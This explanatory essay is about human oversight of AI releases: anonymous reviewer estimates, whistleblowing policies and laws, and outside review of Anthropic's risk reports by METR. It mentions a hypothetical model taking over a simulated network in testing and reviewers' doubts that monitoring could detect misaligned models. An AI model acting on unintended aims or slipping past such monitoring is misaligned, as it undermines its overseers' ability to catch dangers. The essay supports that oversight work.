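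The lab has already agreed on a rule for using the answers. It puts the cost of a three-day delay at 1 and the cost of releasing the model with an unexamined ability of this kind at 10, including harm to people outside the company. If three days of checking would settle the question, waiting is better when

10p > 1, or p > 10%

Here p is the probability that the ability is real. The table shows the private estimates and what might have happened if Tomas had spoken first and each of the others had moved four-fifths of the way toward his number.

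| Reviewer | Private estimate | After hearing Tomas first |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 2% | 2% |
| Product manager | 10% | 3.6% |
| Security engineer | 15% | 4.6% |
| Safety researcher from another team | 25% | 6.6% |
| Ines | 40% | 9.6% |
| Average | 18.4% | 5.3% |

The private estimates support delaying the release. If Tomas had spoken first, even Ines's estimate would have fallen below the limit, and the same people would have released the model on the same evidence.

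The coordinator now shows everyone the five private numbers without names. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a single challenge to a majority frees other people, even if the challenger is wrong. The 25% and 40% estimates provide that challenge before anyone has to speak. The group discusses the reasons behind the highest and lowest numbers, with Tomas speaking last, and everyone writes a second estimate. Before the launch, the person who approves the release must reply in writing to anyone whose estimate is still above 10%. The lab keeps both sets of estimates so it can later see how much the discussion changed them.

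Averaging helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each estimate is typically off by 15 points, and the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of r, the average is typically off by

15 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

For five reviewers with unrelated errors, this comes to 6.7 points. If the correlation is 0.5, it is 11.6, and adding reviewers could not bring it below 10.6. Reviewers who read only Tomas's summary would share his mistakes, so they need to read the logs too, and at least one should inspect how the team set up the test.

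The review has weaknesses too. In a group of five, Tomas can probably guess who wrote 40%, so Ines may write 15% to be safe. After twenty uneventful releases, people may write 1% without opening the logs. The lab also has to choose reviewers who have seen the worrying results or will look for them.

Keeping score could make honest estimates more attractive. A common method counts the outcome as 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it wasn't, then squares the gap between the estimate and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the check finds a leaked password and the ability isn't real, Tomas scores 0.0004 and Ines 0.16. If the ability is real, he scores about 0.96 and she scores 0.36. If they faced many cases like this one and the danger was real in 30% of them, Tomas would look like the better judge seven times out of ten, but his average score would be 0.29 and hers 0.22. The lab would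 need about a hundred such cases to clearly distinguish that difference from luck, and until then most of Ines's colleagues would probably remember the more frequent cases in which Tomas looked right.

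## Reporting channels, legal protection and outside review

Not every lab will run a release review like this, and Tomas could ignore its result. Ines could then show the two runs to someone who doesn't report to him, such as a compliance officer, a government agency or an outside reviewer. If she uses a protected channel, rules against retaliation limit what the lab can do to her.

Such rules work best against punishments that leave a record. If the lab fires Ines, cancels her shares or sues her for breaking a contract, she can show a court the letter. The usual remedies are compensation or getting her job back, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. This protection can greatly reduce the financial risk for some employees. Someone with $2 million in shares who sees a 5% chance of losing them by speaking up faces an expected loss of $100,000. A rule that cut the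 chance to 1% would reduce that loss to $20,000.

But no court can make Tomas respect her. He can stop asking for her opinion or choose someone else for his next big project, and he may sincerely believe that he chose the better researcher. In the model of speaking and silence, a protected channel removes harms beyond lost status (L) but may not reduce L.

### The contracts OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

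In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements or lose shares they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the agreements would have barred those who signed from ever criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts alone. This choice put Daniel Kokotajlo's equity at risk. The threat was purely financial, and it came as employees were leaving, when they had the least reason to worry about their colleagues' respect.

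OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. A second dispute followed in July, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. The company denied ever trying to block such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

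OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). When the first dispute became public, its employees therefore had a seemingly safe way to raise concerns internally, but they were also presented with a contract when they left. An outsider who wants to know how freely a lab's staff can speak has to read their contracts as well as the whistleblowing policy.

In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it now used non-disparagement terms only when both sides agreed not to criticize each other. It still had confidentiality clauses that could limit public statements, but they allowed reports inside the company and to regulators. Under terms like these, Ines could describe the two runs to a government agency but probably not to a journalist.

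Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any other lab could have written the same contract. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap in California.

### What OpenAI does with a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised and published in January, applies to employees, interns and contractors. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from AI safety concerns, such as unsafe behavior by a model or a gap in the launch process. OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, even if they have no proof. Ines could honestly believe that while suspecting a leaked password.

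OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can contact the Compliance team directly or anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance can exchange messages with anonymous reporters without learning who they are. The company's earlier policy, OpenAI (2024), suggested reporting to managers, human resources, the legal team or the hotline. The legal team was an awkward choice because its duty is to the company, not to the person reporting.

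OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, investigate it and give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, compliance and subject experts instead check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee, or they can conclude that the right people have already considered it. OpenAI says that this is not a formal investigation, and it gives no timetable.

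The check fits Ines's problem well, because the people approving the release may never have heard of the two runs. But it would have to happen within two days, and a misconduct report could take that long just to be acknowledged. Anonymity would also protect her less than it protects an accountant in a company of 50,000 people. If only three researchers opened the overnight log, a report about it narrows the possible sources to those three, and Tomas may know which of them worries most.

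OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers some forms of lost status, including a pattern of deliberately isolating people or singling them out for negative treatment because they raised a concern. It excludes honest feedback and performance management. If Tomas stopped inviting Ines to meetings, she would have to show that her report was the reason.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's. By AIWI's count, OpenAI has at least partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still has no appeal process. It is also unclear whether employees could enforce in court any promises that go beyond existing law, because American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

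### Other labs' policies

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other internal policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that officer. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An Anthropic researcher in Ines's position could clearly use the anonymous channel if the release would break the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it is less clear that she could use it just because a test result puzzled her.

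Google DeepMind pointed the Future of Life Institute to Google's public code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. AIWI does not count this as publishing a whistleblowing policy. xAI's answers changed during 2025. In an earlier Future of Life Institute survey, xAI reported that it did not allow anonymous reports and that investigators needed management's approval to begin. By November, it reported that staff could report anonymously and that investigators could act independently. Outsiders can't confirm either answer because xAI keeps the policy private.

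| Lab | Published policy | Who receives safety reports | Anonymous reports | Publishes outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance team | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | No dedicated policy published | Yes, by its own account | No |
| xAI | No | Not published | Yes, by its own account | No |
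| Meta | No | Not published | Not published | No |

No major AI company publishes figures on how its whistleblowing channel performs, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. It is reasonable to ask them to, since 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI would like companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied the reporters were.

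A large number of reports could be a good sign, as it was in the hospital units that Edmondson studied. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American companies. The study found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. But well-run companies may attract more reports, so the study doesn't show that a hotline prevents wrongdoing.

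The same kind of records could help a lab detect some of the harms that rules against retaliation miss. Suppose 10% of a lab's researchers normally leave each year, but ten of the 50 who raised a concern left within a year. If they were no more likely to leave than anyone else, ten or more departures would happen only about 2% of the time. The lab could make similar comparisons for promotions and computing budgets. It could notice a pattern that no single employee could prove, though it would have to allow for the possibility that some people reported because they were already unhappy.

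### Dangers that break no law

LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for employees of frontier labs, most of which are based in the state. The section bars employers from retaliating against people who report a violation of the law to the government or within the company. Ines has no violation to report, and even if a check proved that the model could break into real company networks, releasing it might be legal.

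SB 53 partly fills this gap, because it also protects reports of catastrophic risks that involve no violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI gave an example of a report that an earlier draft of the bill might not have protected: an employee warns that a model could guide terrorists in using conventional explosives, a kind of harm the draft did not list. Ines is somewhat better placed, because the law covers cyberattacks, but two unexplained runs may not give her reasonable cause to believe that the danger is that large.

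Under SB 53, the larger developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates on an investigation to the person who reported the concern, and report to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, although the company may provide them in practice. Quarterly reports can bring a warning to officers and directors even if a manager left it out of a summary, but they would come too late for a release two days away.

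Federal law lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This exception may therefore not protect an employee who needs to describe how a model works in order to report a serious but legal danger.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including former employees, job applicants and contractors. It also protects those who go public in some circumstances, which OpenAI's policy lists in an appendix for its European staff. An employee may qualify if nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report within the legal time limit, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if the authorities might expose her to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence. An employee in the EU could therefore sometimes speak to a newspaper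 and keep her legal protection, which SB 53 does not offer. Transformer reports that the EU has also launched a secure tool for reporting breaches of its AI Act. But the directive, like California's older law, mainly covers breaches of law.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Bullock and Arnold, it would protect people who tell their employer or the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also protect people who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal a model. No contract could waive these protections. The act would probably not protect people who report highly speculative future harms or who go to the media.

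The bill has not yet become law, although whistleblower protection has more support from both parties than most AI legislation. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the current proposals. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills a month later.

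American law can also favor people who go outside their company. The Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not cover someone who reports to an employer but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who follows her company's advice and reports internally first may therefore give up some protection.

### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

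Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, and recorded 58 facts about each. The cases include David Lochridge, whom OceanGate fired. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third partly out of a grudge. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although only four people used an official process that could have paid them.

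Between 43% and 83% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, and between 57% and 67% suffered it. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unfair dismissal. Speaking up harmed the careers of about half of them and helped the careers of 17% to 30%. Outcomes varied so much that a potential whistleblower could find a case to support almost any expectation.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. More may want it than this suggests, because the sample came from public lists, which may miss anonymous whistleblowers. If half of all whistleblowers stayed anonymous, but each was only 15% as likely as a named one to be listed, about 13% of the sample would be anonymous, which is the share Beri and Baker found. The sample also contains only people whose reports succeeded, so we can't tell from it whether legal protection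 makes anyone more likely to speak.

Other figures seem to link internal reporting to retaliation, but they come from different groups. AIWI cites SEC data in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, while 95% of retaliation cases involved people who had. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. Some of the difference may reflect secrecy, because an employer can't retaliate against someone whose report it doesn't know about. An anonymous internal channel could also provide secrecy.

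Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does with awards of 10% to 30%. This could make up for lost equity or a lost job. It would not help Ines unless the lab had broken a rule that carries a penalty. Colleagues who doubted her motives might also trust her even less if they thought she was hoping for a reward. Someone would also have to read the tips. The SEC received about 25,000 in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people.

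### Confidential reporting by pilots and hospital staff

Aviation separates reports from punishment more completely than the labs do. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, since 1976. Pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to fine them or suspend their licenses. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually imposes no penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

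The pilot benefits from admitting a mistake, while few researchers can expect to benefit from reporting a flaw in their own experiment. The system also protects a reporter's reputation better than a rule against retaliation does, because colleagues can't think less of someone for a report they never hear about.

A report from an AI lab would be harder to disguise than one from aviation. Thousands of flights a day run into similar problems, but an account of an unreleased model taking over a simulated network could come from only a few labs, and perhaps from only one team within a lab. The aviation system is also most useful for finding recurring hazards, so it is less suited to Ines's case, in which someone needs to look at one test before Thursday.

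After a scandal over poor care at Stafford Hospital, a 2015 review by the lawyer Robert Francis led hospitals in England's National Health Service to appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians. A guardian helps staff raise a concern and makes sure that someone responds, but doesn't normally investigate it. Guardians could help a nurse who fears her consultant's disapproval, because they can approach managers without naming her. They now handle more than 30,000 cases a year, many of them about colleagues' behavior rather than patients' safety. That total doesn't measure how many staff stayed silent or whether hospitals became safer.

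Penny Dash's review of the country's patient safety bodies recommended closing the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, and the government accepted this in July 2025. Other bodies were to take over the office's work, and hospitals would keep their guardians. Guardians work for the same hospitals that staff complain about, so losing their national office could make it harder for them to challenge senior managers. A guardian at a lab would face the same problem if their salary and promotion depended on the executives who wanted the launch.

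### Reviewers who don't work for the lab

All these channels depend on an employee deciding to report something. Outside reviewers can look for problems themselves, and their careers do not depend on Tomas's opinion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting on unintended aims was low.

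The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

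An employee who wrote this about her own company might worry about her next performance review. The reviewers had less to lose, but they were not fully independent. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. But reviewers who hope to be invited back may soften their criticism even if nobody asks them to.

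The review also relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. If researchers like Ines had left a worrying result in a log that never reached the people who wrote the report, the reviewers could not have known about it. Outside review of this kind can catch weak arguments and missing safeguards, but it can miss whatever employees kept from their managers.

METR has since gained much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

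The first results appeared on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose this. Its reviewers saw far more than before, but because of the removals the public has to take more of their reasoning on trust.

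Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, then updated its review, and expected the company to make the changes to the public version that the updated review anticipated. Google, Meta and OpenAI also joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

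A lab that admits outside reviewers voluntarily can also stop admitting them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports on a July 2026 assessment for the Future of Life Institute, in which seven outside experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models came close to specified dangers. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and the experts relied largely on public information. Still, before an employee trusts a promise of protection or outside scrutiny, she has reason to ask how easily her company could withdraw it.

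Even reviewers with full access can't read everything. Suppose a lab has 1,000 test logs and five contain a serious problem that nobody has reported. A reviewer who reads 100 logs chosen at random has about a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five. If Ines told the reviewer which night to look at, the chance of finding her two runs would be close to 100%. She would still have to trust the reviewer to keep her name confidential, but she would not have to prove that the danger was real or ask Tomas for a delay.
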